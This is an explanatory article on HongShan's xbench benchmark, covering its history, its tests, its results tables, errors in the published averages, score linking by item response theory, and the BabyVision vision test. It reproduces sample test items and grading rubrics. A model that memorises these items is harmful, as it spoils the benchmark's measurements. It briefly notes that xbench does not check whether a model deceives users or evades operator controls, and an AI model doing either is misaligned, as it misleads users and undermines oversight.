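# xbench: the AI benchmark built by the venture firm HongShan

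## What is xbench, who built it and why?

xbench is a set of tests for AI models and AI agents, built by the Chinese venture capital firm HongShan (HSG). The firm used it in-house for more than two years to follow the progress of AI, and opened it to the public in late May 2025. The first public release had four tests. ScienceQA poses graduate-level science questions and DeepSearch sets research problems on the Chinese web. The other two take their tasks from paid work: finding candidates for a job, and finding influencers for an advertising campaign. HSG calls xbench "evergreen" because it promises to keep replacing the questions.

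HongShan began in 2005 as Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese arm of the American investor Sequoia Capital. Neil Shen, one of its two founders, still runs it. In June 2023 Sequoia announced that it would split into three independent firms: Sequoia Capital for the United States and Europe, Peak XV Partners for India and Southeast Asia, and HongShan for China. Altss, an investor directory, attributes the split to geopolitical tension and diverging regulation, and says HongShan kept its team, portfolio and strategy. HongShan managed about $56 billion in 2023 and had about 300 staff. It also invests in Chinese AI and holds stakes in companies whose products xbench ranks.

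A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search. For example, if asked for people who review air fryers, a plain chatbot will produce some names, while an agent can search YouTube, open the channels, check who watches them and come back with a list.

Benchmarks become less useful over time in two ways. One is saturation, when leading systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If five models all score between 97 and 99, their order is mostly noise. The other is contamination, when questions or answers leak into a model's training data, or into the search results an agent reads while it works, so a good score may reflect memory more than ability. To limit contamination, the xbench team encrypts its public question files and asks users not to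 post the decrypted text online.

### The in-house years

According to HSG's launch statement, *Introducing xbench*, the firm began evaluating the main models every month and holding internal briefings on the results after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. It started writing its first set of private questions in March 2023. MIT Technology Review dates the start of xbench's development to 2022, which fits HSG's account if one counts from the monthly evaluations rather than the first questions.

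HSG has published two retired questions from that first set, which show how simple the early test was. One is "What is the square root of a banana?", presumably to check whether a chatbot notices that a question has no answer. In the other, Jane Doe wants to become the most successful investor and succeeds after much effort, and the model has to name a fitting proverb. The main models scored about 20–30% on this set at first and about 90–100% eighteen months later.

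So in October 2024 HSG replaced every question on which models had reached perfect scores with new ones that required longer reasoning and some basic tool use. One published example uses an odd function f, for which f(−x) = −f(x), and an even function g, for which g(−x) = g(x). The model has to determine whether the product of f(f(g(f(g(f(x)))))) with itself is odd, even or neither. The answer is even. Replacing x with −x changes the sign of the innermost f, but the g around it cancels that change, so the rest of the expression stays the same. A model that works from the inside outwards needs only a couple of steps, while one that counts the f's and g's can easily go wrong.

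The other example is the clerical task of merging all files in a folder whose names match "result_*.txt" into a single file, in ascending numeric order. An ordinary alphabetical sort would get the order wrong, because it puts result_10 ahead of result_2.

This second set lasted about six months before the main models were close to perfect scores again.

It is tempting to read the two lifespans, eighteen months and then six, as a measure of how much AI progress had sped up. They can't quite bear that. HSG gives no starting score for the October 2024 set, and a set on which models begin at 60% will fill up sooner than one on which they begin at 20%. The launch statement also has no model names and no monthly results, so the figures rest on the firm's word. In one respect, though, they are better evidence than the saturation of a public test would be. HSG kept these questions private, which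 makes it less likely that models had simply seen the answers. (Less likely, not impossible: whoever tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it.)

### Two problems, and the design that came out of them

In March 2025 HSG began a third upgrade of the question bank, then paused to consider whether to continue in the same way.

One of HSG's doubts about writing harder questions was whether the economic value of AI really tracks its ability to solve extremely difficult problems. It gave two examples. Coding is worth a great deal, and AI has become good at it very quickly, but moving bricks on a building site is nearly impossible for AI. A task's difficulty for AI is therefore a poor guide to its value. HSG offers no measurements to support the examples, and moving bricks is an odd choice because nobody would have included it in a test of chatbots. But the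 concern is reasonable for a firm that wants to know which products customers will buy, since a model's score on parity puzzles and proverbs can rise from 30% to 95% without showing whether the model could do an afternoon's work for a recruiter.

HSG thought this through using search as an example. As a research problem, search progresses in difficulty from one-step questions to web search to problems in which the system has to chain several findings together, but in the market it covers many different jobs. HSG imagines a maker of smart projectors that wants to reach technology enthusiasts under 35 who live alone in the Middle East. An agent would have to find suitable creators on Chinese and English platforms, predict how click-through rates differ between Dubai and Riyadh, and propose a combination. In a second example, a startup wants a lead engineer who has worked with one of two well-known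 AI laboratories, and information about such people is scattered across code repositories, research papers and social media. HSG estimates that this search might take a senior headhunter and a technical researcher a week by hand.

HSG therefore split xbench into two tracks. AGI Tracking, which includes ScienceQA and DeepSearch, tests general abilities and is meant to be very hard. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a hoped-for AI that can do most intellectual work.) The other track, Profession-Aligned, takes its tasks from the work of particular professions, starting with recruitment and marketing. HSG's *Real-World Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a longer account of the framework, describes how the general track serves as an early warning for the professional one. When scores on DeepSearch rose quickly, the firm took this as a sign that AI would soon be able to screen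 candidates and choose influencers, and built the professional tests on that basis.

The professional track also has a stopping rule, the clearest break with the old habit of writing ever harder questions. For each task, HSG sets a target for what it calls tech-market fit (TMF), the point at which an agent does the task well and cheaply enough for customers to pay for it. Once an agent reaches that point, HSG stops making the task harder.

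xbench tests agents on recruitment and marketing, two fields chosen partly for their commercial value. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanies the benchmark, calculates an agent's productive value by multiplying the maturity of the technology, the value of a single task and the number of such tasks. The team prefers professions in which the technology is half ready, because new products face too much competition where it is mature and there is nothing to sell yet where it is undeveloped. They put the global recruitment market at about $700 billion and online marketing at about $650 billion, though the tests cover much smaller slices of each. Matching influencers to advertisers, for instance, is worth about $35 billion. People in both fields also spend long hours collecting and sifting information, which is what search agents do. The team is open about choosing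 fields as an investor would, and hopes the tests will help to discover "rising stars" among products.

They also cite a precedent, arguing that tests built around coding and customer service sped up the rise of companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. That is plausible, but the paper does not separate the effect of the tests from that of better models.

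In March 2025, HSG also doubted that its tests could track progress over time, because each time it changed the questions, the new scores could not be compared with the old ones. If a model scored 80% on the old set and its successor scored 55% on the new one, the successor might be much better, a little better or no better at all. Retesting the old model on the new questions would help, but by then the companies have usually moved on to new versions and may have withdrawn the old one. HSG compares this to assessing a startup, where it wants to see the founders' "growth curve", which its own tests could not show for AI.

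Keeping the questions fixed would have solved this but brought back the older problem of published questions leaking and models learning them. Agents are also difficult to test because they work on the live web. Chen and colleagues point out that the same task can give a different result a few months later if the pages it depends on have changed.

HSG responded by promising to refresh the questions in ScienceQA and DeepSearch every quarter and report results monthly. To put scores from different rounds on a common scale, it proposed using item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of results, even when some results are missing. For the professional tests, HSG planned to collect new tasks from practitioners' daily work as they came up, instead of writing a full exam in advance.

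### The people who built it

The paper lists ten core contributors and 23 others. Kaiyuan Chen is listed first, and Yuan Gong (Gong Yuan in Chinese name order) is last among the core contributors. F4 Fund, another investor directory, lists a "Gongyuan" as HongShan's partner for AI and technology.

The xbench paper lists 18 universities as affiliations, among them Tsinghua, Peking, Stanford, MIT and Oxford, but not HongShan, so a reader could easily mistake xbench for a university project. The link to the firm appears in a footnote, which gives a hongshan.com address for Gong, one of the two contacts for correspondence. The affiliation list is alphabetical and does not match people to institutions, so it doesn't show who was a student, a faculty member or on HongShan's payroll. Nor does it show that any of the universities endorsed the work. HongShan owns the benchmark and invests in the field,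 so leaving it off the list is a real omission, even though the firm discloses the connection on its own website.

Little is on record about the backgrounds of the other core contributors: Yixin Ren, Yang Liu, Xiaobo Hu, Haotong Tian, Tianbao Xie, Fangfu Liu, Haoye Zhang and Hongzhang Liu. A few of the team's names also appear in the paper's bibliography. A Tianbao Xie is the first author of OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate real computer software, and a Kaiyuan Chen co-wrote a 2025 study of how language models' results on practical tests improve with scale. These are probably the same people, which would mean that members of the team had built and studied evaluations before.

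Seven of the group's ten members also worked on *AgentIF-OneDay* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), a later xbench paper about everyday office and household tasks. Chen is again a core contributor, and Gong, Ren, Hu and Yang Liu are supervisors.

People outside this circle supplied much of the test material. PhD students and industry practitioners wrote the science questions. For recruitment, the team worked with what HSG calls "leading headhunting firms", which it does not name. Chen and colleagues asked experts how they divide their working week and which parts matter most, then considered whether AI could attempt each part and whether anyone could score the result. Searching for candidates met both conditions, but gathering information by cold call did not, because nobody had a clear way to score it. The headhunters supplied 50 cases from their own business. Marketing companies supplied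 another 50 from past campaigns and identified the influencers their clients had finally chosen, and the team removed company and product names.

### Three launch dates

Accounts of the launch give different dates because HSG released xbench in stages. The announcement came first, and the Chinese business outlet TMTPOST reported it on 26 May 2025 in *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool Focused on Real-World*, which still used the firm's old name, Sequoia China. That report and HSG's statement both mention a research paper released at the same time, but the public preprint dates from 16 June, so an earlier version may have circulated with the announcement.

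HSG made the ScienceQA and DeepSearch questions open-source on 17 June 2025, about three weeks after the announcement, according to Centizen's newsletter article *XBench*. The project's account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, is called *xbench*. Its dataset pages show 100 questions in each set and a last update on 18 June. The account has no recruitment or marketing set. Outsiders could therefore download and rerun the two general tests, but for the professional ones they had the paper's description, its sample tasks and the scores that HSG reported.

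## How do the tests work, and what did the first results show?

ScienceQA and DeepSearch, the two tests that outsiders can download, use questions with one correct answer, so a grader only has to check whether the system found it. The recruitment and marketing tests require work such as a career profile or a list of influencers, which a second language model grades on a scale. All four tests measure how capable or useful a system is. They don't check whether it would help with a crime, deceive its user or get around its operator's controls, so a high xbench score is not evidence of safety.

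### ScienceQA

For ScienceQA, HSG wants questions with one clear answer that nobody can find with a quick search. Before accepting a question, the team tries it on language models to see whether it is hard enough, checks it against a search engine and sends it to peer reviewers. If the team drops questions that a particular model gets right, that model will score lower on the finished test than an equally good model that wasn't used in the selection. HSG doesn't name the models it used.

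HSG presents ScienceQA as a regularly renewed alternative to older tests of this type, such as GPQA and SuperGPQA. ScienceQA has 100 questions, while SuperGPQA has 26,529 multiple-choice questions from 285 disciplines, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA*, an online table of models' answers. A small set is easier to replace every quarter, but each question is worth a full percentage point of the score.

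OpenAI's o3, at its high-effort setting, led xbench's first published ranking with 60.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.2%, fewer than four questions behind, and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro scored 53.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini-high tied at 50.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 46.6%.

The ranking also has a column called "BoN (N=5)", in which o3 scores 78. BoN usually stands for "best of N", meaning that a question counts as solved if at least one of N attempts is right. xbench's table doesn't define the term, but the scores are consistent with that meaning. Every ordinary score is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if the team averaged five attempts at each of 100 questions, and every best-of-five score is a whole number. If this reading is right, o3 answered correctly in 304 of 500 attempts and solved 78 of the 100 questions at least once.

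The gap between the two figures shows that o3's failures were concentrated in certain questions. If every question had been equally hard for it, with a 60.8% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 99 of them in five attempts. Instead it missed 22 questions every time and answered the other 78 correctly in about four attempts out of five. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster Google model, was much less consistent. It averaged 46.2% but solved 70 questions at least once. Getting one right answer in five attempts only helps someone who can recognise it, and a person who needed to ask the question often can't.

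### DeepSearch

DeepSearch tests whether an agent can plan a search, carry it out over several steps and combine what it finds. To take an invented example, a question might ask when the university that trained the architect of a certain provincial museum took its present name. The agent has to identify the museum, then the architect, then the university, and then find the date. If it gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time, it will answer only about 66% of such questions correctly.

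HSG built the test because it thought existing ones covered only parts of this skill. SimpleQA questions call for single facts, so they require retrieval but little planning. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard academic questions that require deep reasoning, but it reveals less about whether a system can search. People wrote and cross-checked all 100 DeepSearch questions, and each has a single identifiable answer. HSG based the test on the Chinese web, partly so that it would depend less on any one source.

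*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) had already released 289 search questions for the Chinese web in April, a month before xbench's launch. HSG doesn't mention that test when it explains why it built its own, which makes the gap it describes sound larger than it was. DeepSearch's more distinctive feature was the promise to keep replacing the questions.

xbench published scores for DeepSearch-2505, its May 2025 question set, in bands instead of exact figures. o3 with search scored "65+" and o4-mini-high with search "60+". Three products shared third place at "50+": Doubao's Deep Think mode, Grok-3's DeeperSearch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research. Bands suit a 100-question test because readers shouldn't make much of a difference of one or two questions. o3 and o4-mini-high, both American products, scored higher than ByteDance's Doubao on the Chinese web, and they did so in an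 ordinary search mode, while Grok and Gemini used modes meant for longer research.

These scores measure whole products, though, so it is hard to say how much of o3's lead came from the model and how much from its search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a search benchmark by a different team, object to tests that run on live web search for this reason. Search services change and their workings are mostly hidden, so other people can't easily repeat a result or compare two agents fairly. A fixed collection of documents would solve that but make the test less like real use.

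A language model also checks the answers. xbench's public code uses Gemini 2.0 Flash by default. Each question has one short correct answer, so checking it requires little judgment, but grading the professional tests requires much more.

### What the professional tests include

The tests could include only tasks that AI could attempt and someone could score, which excluded much of both professions. In recruitment, Chen and colleagues decided that interviews met neither condition. Career guidance failed only because nobody could score it clearly, and working out the structure of a company's teams failed only because AI couldn't do it at the time. They left out salary negotiation and other conversations because they had no automated way to test them. They estimate that collecting information takes up more than half of a recruiter's time, so the test could be missing nearly half the job. The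 missing part may be more valuable, since HSG notes that senior recruiters spend much of their time building long-term relationships, negotiating pay and getting candidates to accept offers.

The marketing test is even narrower and covers only the search for influencers. Chen and colleagues thought AI could write advertisements and produce videos, but they saw no clear way to score the results. They excluded price negotiation because they thought AI couldn't yet do it and saw no clear way to score it. The test also omits some tasks they considered both feasible and scorable, such as predicting an influencer's traffic and reviewing finished videos.

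The examples in HSG's launch statement are therefore more ambitious than the tests. In the headhunting example, the agent finishes by drafting an email to the candidate, and in the smart-projector example it has to predict click-through rates in two cities, but the published tests grade neither task.

### Recruitment: from a name to a grade

The headhunters' 50 cases come in three kinds. In company mapping, the agent reads a job description and names the companies or teams where a recruiter should look. In info-to-people, it gets a list of requirements and must find everyone who meets them, without being told how many there are. In people-to-info, it gets a name and part of a CV and must fill in the rest. Chen and colleagues confirmed that public information was enough to solve every case. A human would need more than 40 minutes for 38% of the cases and less than five minutes for 12%.

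One published people-to-info case concerns Ming Li, a backend developer. The prompt gives Li's computer science degree and Li's job titles and dates at four companies, labelled A to D. The agent has to write a comprehensive but concise account of Li's background. It is told that a language model will use the account to answer questions about Li, but it isn't shown the three questions: what Li achieved at Company A, which projects Li developed at Company B, and how to sum up Li's skills and industry experience.

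The judge then receives the agent's account, the questions and the headhunter's reference answers, which are quite specific. At Company B, for example, Li redesigned a music playback service and cut its delay by 40%. The judge grades the account from 1 to 5:

| Grade | What the account must do | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answer every question, with nothing invented | 100 |
| 4 | Answer most questions, with no invented experience | 75 |
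| 3 | Cover about half of the reference answers, with a little that is untrue | 50 |
| 2 | Cover about a fifth, with unacceptable inventions | 25 |
| 1 | Fail to match, or consist mostly of invented experience | 0 |

So an accurate account of Li's work at both companies that leaves out the wider summary should get a 4, or 75 points. A headhunter would need about 30 minutes for the same task.

The scale combines completeness and truthfulness in a single grade, so an account that answers all three questions but adds a job Li never held doesn't fit any grade. The judge may also miss the false job, because the published prompt gives it no source on Li's career beyond the information in the task and the reference answers. It therefore has no dependable way to distinguish an invented job from a real one that the headhunter left out.

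Chen and colleagues used only information that people had disclosed about themselves. But an agent that declined to compile a profile of a private person would get a low grade, because the scale gives no credit for caution.

### Marketing: a rubric made from past choices

For the marketing test, Chen and colleagues collected profiles of 836 influencers, or about 17 for each of the agencies' 50 briefs. The agent can search YouTube, Instagram and TikTok with whatever tools it has, and returns a list of names and links, with the most promising first.

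One brief is for a dual-basket air fryer due out in October. The client wants 15 influencers in North America for a total of $50,000, with 40% of the budget going to YouTube and 30% each to TikTok and Instagram. The client is looking for food and health creators, kitchen gadget reviewers and people who make buying guides. Their audiences should include fitness enthusiasts, busy families and "party snack lovers".

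Thousands of influencers could fit a brief like this, so the team uses the client's past choices to define a good answer. An automated system collects each chosen influencer's profile, recent video results, audience and earlier brand deals. A language model summarises each profile and suggests why the client picked that person. It then combines the summaries with the brief into a description of the ideal influencer, which becomes the rubric, the list of criteria for scoring. Separately, the model sorts the brief's conditions into necessary and flexible ones and weights each from 1 to 10. For the air fryer, the rubric might include regular cooking videos, a mostly North American audience and earlier work with kitchen brands. These criteria are a guess, since the team didn't publish the finished rubric.

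The judge compares each influencer on the agent's list with the portrait, grades every criterion from 1 to 5, gives an overall grade and decides whether to select that person. The team then combines the results into a score for the task.

This is a clever way to grade a question with no single right answer, because an agent can earn credit for a good influencer the client had never heard of. But it rewards similarity to past choices, and the test has no data on whether the chosen influencers sold any air fryers. Chen and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of how often a client would accept the agent's suggestions, though they didn't show the suggestions to any clients. The judge also evaluates influencers one at a time. Fifteen people who each suit the product could together cost far more than $50,000, and the published prompts include no check for that.

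### The results of May 2025

Chen and colleagues tested ten products through their ordinary web interfaces, with search switched on. They left DeepSeek R1 out of the marketing test because it couldn't access sources such as YouTube. The companies have long since switched to newer models, so the scores are a historical baseline.

| Product | Recruitment average | Company mapping | People-to-info | Info-to-people | Marketing average |
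|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.5 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 50.8 |
| Perplexity-Search | 64.4 | 88.5 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4 | 86.5 | 47.2 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 61.4 | 71.3 | 50.1 | 62.9 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 84.5 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Perplexity-Research | 59.1 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 75.0 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
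| DeepSeek R1 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 42.2 | 34.8 | not tested |
| Grok3-Search | 47.1 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

o3 came first in both professions and GPT-4o last in both. Chen and colleagues credit o3's strong search and the way OpenAI trained it, by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and note that GPT-4o tended to give short answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test either.

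Perplexity's quick search beat its slower research mode in recruitment. The team thinks this may be because longer research gives a model more chances to invent things. The two modes tied on company mapping, and most of the gap comes from info-to-people tasks, where a wrong name is a serious error. In marketing, the research mode won by almost six points, so longer research doesn't hurt in every field.

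Some scores look odd given the grading instructions. In company mapping, the judge is supposed to give a 3 for covering 85% of the headhunter's list and a 4 for covering 95%. GPT-4o, the weakest product, scored 62.5, which works out to an average grade of 3.5. It is hard to believe that it usually covered about 90% of the list, especially as the judge ignores any names beyond the length of the headhunter's list. Perhaps the lists were easy to guess or had entries so broad that many answers would match, or the judge may have graded more generously than instructed.

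On info-to-people tasks, an agent that admits it found nobody can get a 2, which is worth 25 points. Grok3-Search averaged 13.3, so it would have scored higher if it had received a 2 for that admission in every case.

### How far to trust the rankings

A different set of 50 cases would have produced somewhat different averages, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars to show how different. Some other leaderboards show this uncertainty, including those of the AI data company Scale AI, which prints a 95% confidence interval next to each score.

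The paper doesn't report how much the gap between two products varies from case to case, but a rough margin of error can be calculated by assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, a little more than one grade. Dividing 30 by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of about 4.2 points for the average gap, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. o3's 14-point lead in recruitment is well outside that margin, but only 7 points separate second place from seventh, so the order of those products could easily be chance. In marketing, each score combines grades for several influencers and may vary less. But even with half the assumed spread, the margin would be about 4 points, and o3 led Claude by only 3.2.

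These error bars wouldn't reveal a biased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every answer in both tests, including its own. It gave itself 60.6 in recruitment, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.3, and the two were almost level in marketing. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger model doesn't guarantee a significant advantage, but they acknowledge that Flash may have overrated itself. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. They postponed the checks that could have helped: comparing the judge with human graders, trying other judges and measuring how stable the grades are. Without the human comparison, it is unclear whether a recruiter would agree that work graded 75 is better than work graded 50.

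The published tables also contain errors, which show up when the averages are recalculated from the category scores. According to the text, company mapping makes up 44% of the recruitment cases, people-to-info 26% and info-to-people 30%. With those shares, o3 would average 82.0 instead of the published 78.5. Shares of 28%, 30% and 42% reproduce nine of the ten averages to within 0.1. The exception is Grok3-Search, which would then average 42.3 instead of the published 47.1. The published figure is close to the unweighted mean of its three category scores, so someone may have calculated that row differently.

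The recruitment errors don't change the ranking much. With the shares given in the text, o3 and Perplexity-Search would still rank first and second and the bottom four would keep their order, but o4-mini-high would drop from a tie for third to sixth.

The marketing table has more serious problems. Claude's average of 47.6 can't be right under any weighting, because it is higher than all three of its category scores (46.2 for e-commerce, 46.9 for apps and 43.5 for games). Gemini 2.5 Pro's average is also 0.1 above its best category score. According to the text, apps make up 68% of the briefs and the other two categories 16% each, or eight briefs apiece. With those weights, Grok3-Search would come first with 50.3 and o3 would drop to 47.8. If the table's e-commerce and app headings were swapped by mistake, most of the averages fit better and o3 is first again with 50.2. A swap is therefore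 the more likely explanation, but it doesn't account for Claude's average, and o3's first place in marketing depends on the headings having been swapped.

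## Has xbench kept up with the models, and who uses it?

Since launching xbench, HSG has released one new set of DeepSearch questions and two new tests, well short of the quarterly updates it promised. Outside researchers have adopted DeepSearch anyway, and some still use the first set of questions in 2026.

### What xbench has renewed

On 19 June 2026, a year after the first questions went online, xbench had four datasets on Hugging Face:

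| Dataset | Entries | Last update | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearch (May 2025 questions) | 100 | 18 June 2025 | 1,590 |
| ScienceQA | 100 | 18 June 2025 | 61 |
| DeepSearch-2510 | 100 | 24 October 2025 | 1,020 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 58 | 29 January 2026 | 703 |

A quarterly schedule would have produced about eight new sets by then, four each for ScienceQA and DeepSearch, but only one became public. ScienceQA has had no new public questions, and it seems to have few users, with 61 downloads on Hugging Face, which normally counts downloads over the past month. AgentIF-OneDay, the test of everyday office and household tasks, makes xbench broader but doesn't update either of the original tests.

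The promised monthly results are just as sparse. In March 2026, xbench's GitHub page had DeepSearch scores from only two dates, May and August 2025, and its ScienceQA table listed no models from after the first half of 2025. Chen and colleagues had outlined rounds for June, August, October and December 2025. HSG directs readers to xbench.org for its live leaderboard, so some results may never have been posted on GitHub.

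HSG may also have renewed questions privately. In its launch statement, HSG offers to test developers' products on its "internal, confidential evaluation sets" and lets them decide whether to disclose the results. Keeping questions private is a sensible protection against leaks, but outsiders can't tell how often HSG replaces them. Outsiders also can't tell whether HSG has kept collecting tasks from recruiters and marketers, because it never put the professional tests on Hugging Face.

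### DeepSearch-2510

The one public renewal came with a new ranking, and this time xbench added the cost and time of each task:

| Product | Company | Accuracy (%) | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-Pro | OpenAI | 75+ | $0.085 | 5–8 |
| SuperGrok Expert | xAI | 40+ | $0.08 | 3–5 |
| Fellou | Fellou | 35+ | $2 | 5–8 |
| Minimax Agent | Minimax | 35+ | $1.10 | 8–15 |
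| StepFun Research | StepFun | 35+ | free | 8–15 |
| Flowith | Flowith | 35+ | $0.10 | 8–15 |
| Skywork | Kunlun | 35+ | $0.55 | 3–5 |
| Manus Agent | Manus | 35+ | $0.63 | 3–5 |
| Doubao Deep Research | ByteDance | 35+ | free | 5–8 |
| Genspark Super Agent | MainFunc | 30+ | $0.15 | 3–5 |
| Coze Space | ByteDance | 30+ | free | 2–3 |

The team ran these tests in August 2025, about two months before the questions appeared on Hugging Face, so the products' answers are unlikely to have come from the public file.

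ChatGPT-5-Pro's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the rest is much less reliable. On 100 questions, a score in the high thirties has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is more than the gap between second place and the seven products in third.

Prices varied much more than scores. If ChatGPT-5-Pro gets 75% right at 8.5 cents a question, each correct answer costs about 11 cents. Fellou, at 35% and $2 a question, costs about $5.70 per correct answer, or about fifty times as much. These figures are probably what users pay, not what the companies spend, since StepFun and ByteDance still have to pay for the computing behind their "free" answers. ChatGPT-5-Pro's 8.5 cents may likewise be a subscription fee spread over many questions. Price is what matters to a customer deciding what to buy, but it can rise once a company stops subsidising its product.

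### Comparing scores from different rounds

o3 led the May ranking with at least 65%, and ChatGPT-5-Pro led the August one with at least 75%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the frontier moved by ten points, because the questions had changed too. Grok and Doubao both scored lower in August than other versions of those products had in May, which suggests that the new questions were harder.

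This is the problem HSG hoped to solve with item response theory (IRT). Chen and colleagues use a standard version, in which the probability p that an agent answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If its ability is one unit higher, so that θ − b = 1, its chance is 0.62 on a question with a = 0.5 and 0.88 on one with a = 2. For an agent one unit below the difficulty, the chances are 0.38 and 0.12. Going from the weaker agent to the stronger one therefore adds 24 percentage points on the first question and 76 on the second.

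So the curve gets steeper as a increases. The paper and HSG's framework page both get this backwards. For questions of high discrimination, the paper describes a "gentler slope" and the page a "more gradual" curve. The formula itself is correct, so the error did not necessarily affect any calculations.

A harder problem is that the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 3 to every θ and every b in a round leaves each agent's chance on each question unchanged. This does no harm within one round, but if two rounds have no questions or agents in common, you can shift all the θ and b values in one of them by any amount without making the fit worse. The fit therefore can't show whether the agents improved a lot and the questions got much harder, or neither changed. Finding out requires running an unchanged agent in both rounds or repeating some of the questions.

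xbench's two DeepSearch rankings don't have a single product version in common. Other people's tests can provide a rough link. Wizwand's *Deep Information Retrieval and Research on xbench DeepSearch*, an online table of scores, has results from November 2025, apparently on the May questions, since its 67 for o3 fits xbench's own "65+". Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on xbench DeepSearch 2510 (test)* has results from April 2026 on the October questions. Three models appear under the same name in both:

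| Model | May 2025 questions | October 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71 | 44 |
| GLM-4.6 | 70 | 47 |

If we treat each set as a single question with a = 1, a 71% chance of success puts DeepSeek-V3.2's ability 0.90 above the difficulty of the May set, and a 51% chance puts it 0.04 above that of the October set. The October set is therefore 0.86 units harder. The other two models give differences of 1.14 and 0.97, so the average of the three is about one unit. On that basis, o3, which scored 65% in May, would have scored about 41% on the October questions. ChatGPT-5-Pro scored at least 75% on those questions, so the frontier would have moved by about 34 points.

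This is a rough estimate, because the researchers tested months apart and probably with different search tools. GPT-5's score also fell by less, from 77.8 to 66, although the two tables may refer to different settings. An estimate based only on GPT-5 would put o3 at about 51% on the October questions and the gain at 24 points, still more than double the gain in the raw scores.

Chen and colleagues tried item response theory (IRT) on data from OpenCompass, a separate leaderboard that has changed its questions every one to three months since February 2024. The models' estimated abilities rose over time. Google's Gemini improved rapidly after October 2024, and DeepSeek jumped with the releases of V2 and R1.

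That is encouraging, but it was already clear that these models had improved. A stronger test would have been to hide some of the scores and check whether the method could predict them. The method is also harder to apply to agents than to the models on OpenCompass, because the web changes between rounds, so even a repeated question isn't a fixed reference point. The formula is for answers that are right or wrong, so it suits DeepSearch but not the recruitment test, which grades answers from 1 to 5.

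Both the paper and HSG's framework page contain a promise to report ability scores for agents from then on, but in March 2026 xbench's GitHub page still had only raw scores. Outsiders can't properly calculate ability scores from the DeepSearch rankings, because that requires each product's result on each question and xbench publishes only bands.

### BabyVision: a new test of basic sight

xbench's other new test moves away from search altogether. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, a joint project of xbench and a group called UniPat AI, test whether models can do things with pictures that need hardly any language. Some of the 388 questions ask the model to find the odd one out among similar shapes or follow a line through a tangle. Others involve counting stacked blocks, some of them out of sight, or continuing a pattern.

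The team took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. It chose about 100 example images, collected about 4,000 similar ones from the internet, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. A language model grades the answers, and the team reports that its grades always matched those of human graders. The recruitment and marketing tests had no such check.

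Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4% and Doubao-1.8 with 30.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes when counting blocks, while no model scored above 20.5%. On following lines through crossings, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, but most of the other models scored zero.

The comparison with children attracted the most attention. The results are more mixed than the headline on the technology news site The Decoder, *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, or the paper's abstract, which is nearly as strong. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, but Gemini scored above that average and about 20 points below six-year-olds. The children took a short version with only 20 questions, so 20 points is four questions. The 80 children,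 20 in each of four age groups, all came from one school.

Chen, Xie and colleagues think models fail because they lose detail when they turn a picture into words. In one example, three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini describes each route in words and switches to the wrong line at a crossing.

The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (December 2026) points to another possible cause, the scale at which a model takes in the picture. Vision models cut an image into small squares and convert each into a token, a list of numbers that the language part of the model can process. In one experiment, the model Qwen3.8 had to count small shapes in a strip ten tokens long. It was correct at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more than ten. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the same tokens every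 time, so the tokens contained the information but the language part of the model couldn't use it. In another example, the model miscounted the stripes on a shoe until the team enlarged the photograph.

Tools that crop and enlarge an image should help if scale is part of the problem, and they seem to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a page of test results for one of the company's later models, gives a BabyVision score of 39.8 without tools and 68.5 when the model can write and run Python code. One competitor in the same table reaches 80.2 with Python. Without it, the best of the five models gets 51.6, barely above Gemini's score in the original paper. So BabyVision can still measure plenty of improvement in unaided vision, but much less in what models can do with ordinary tools.

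### Who uses xbench

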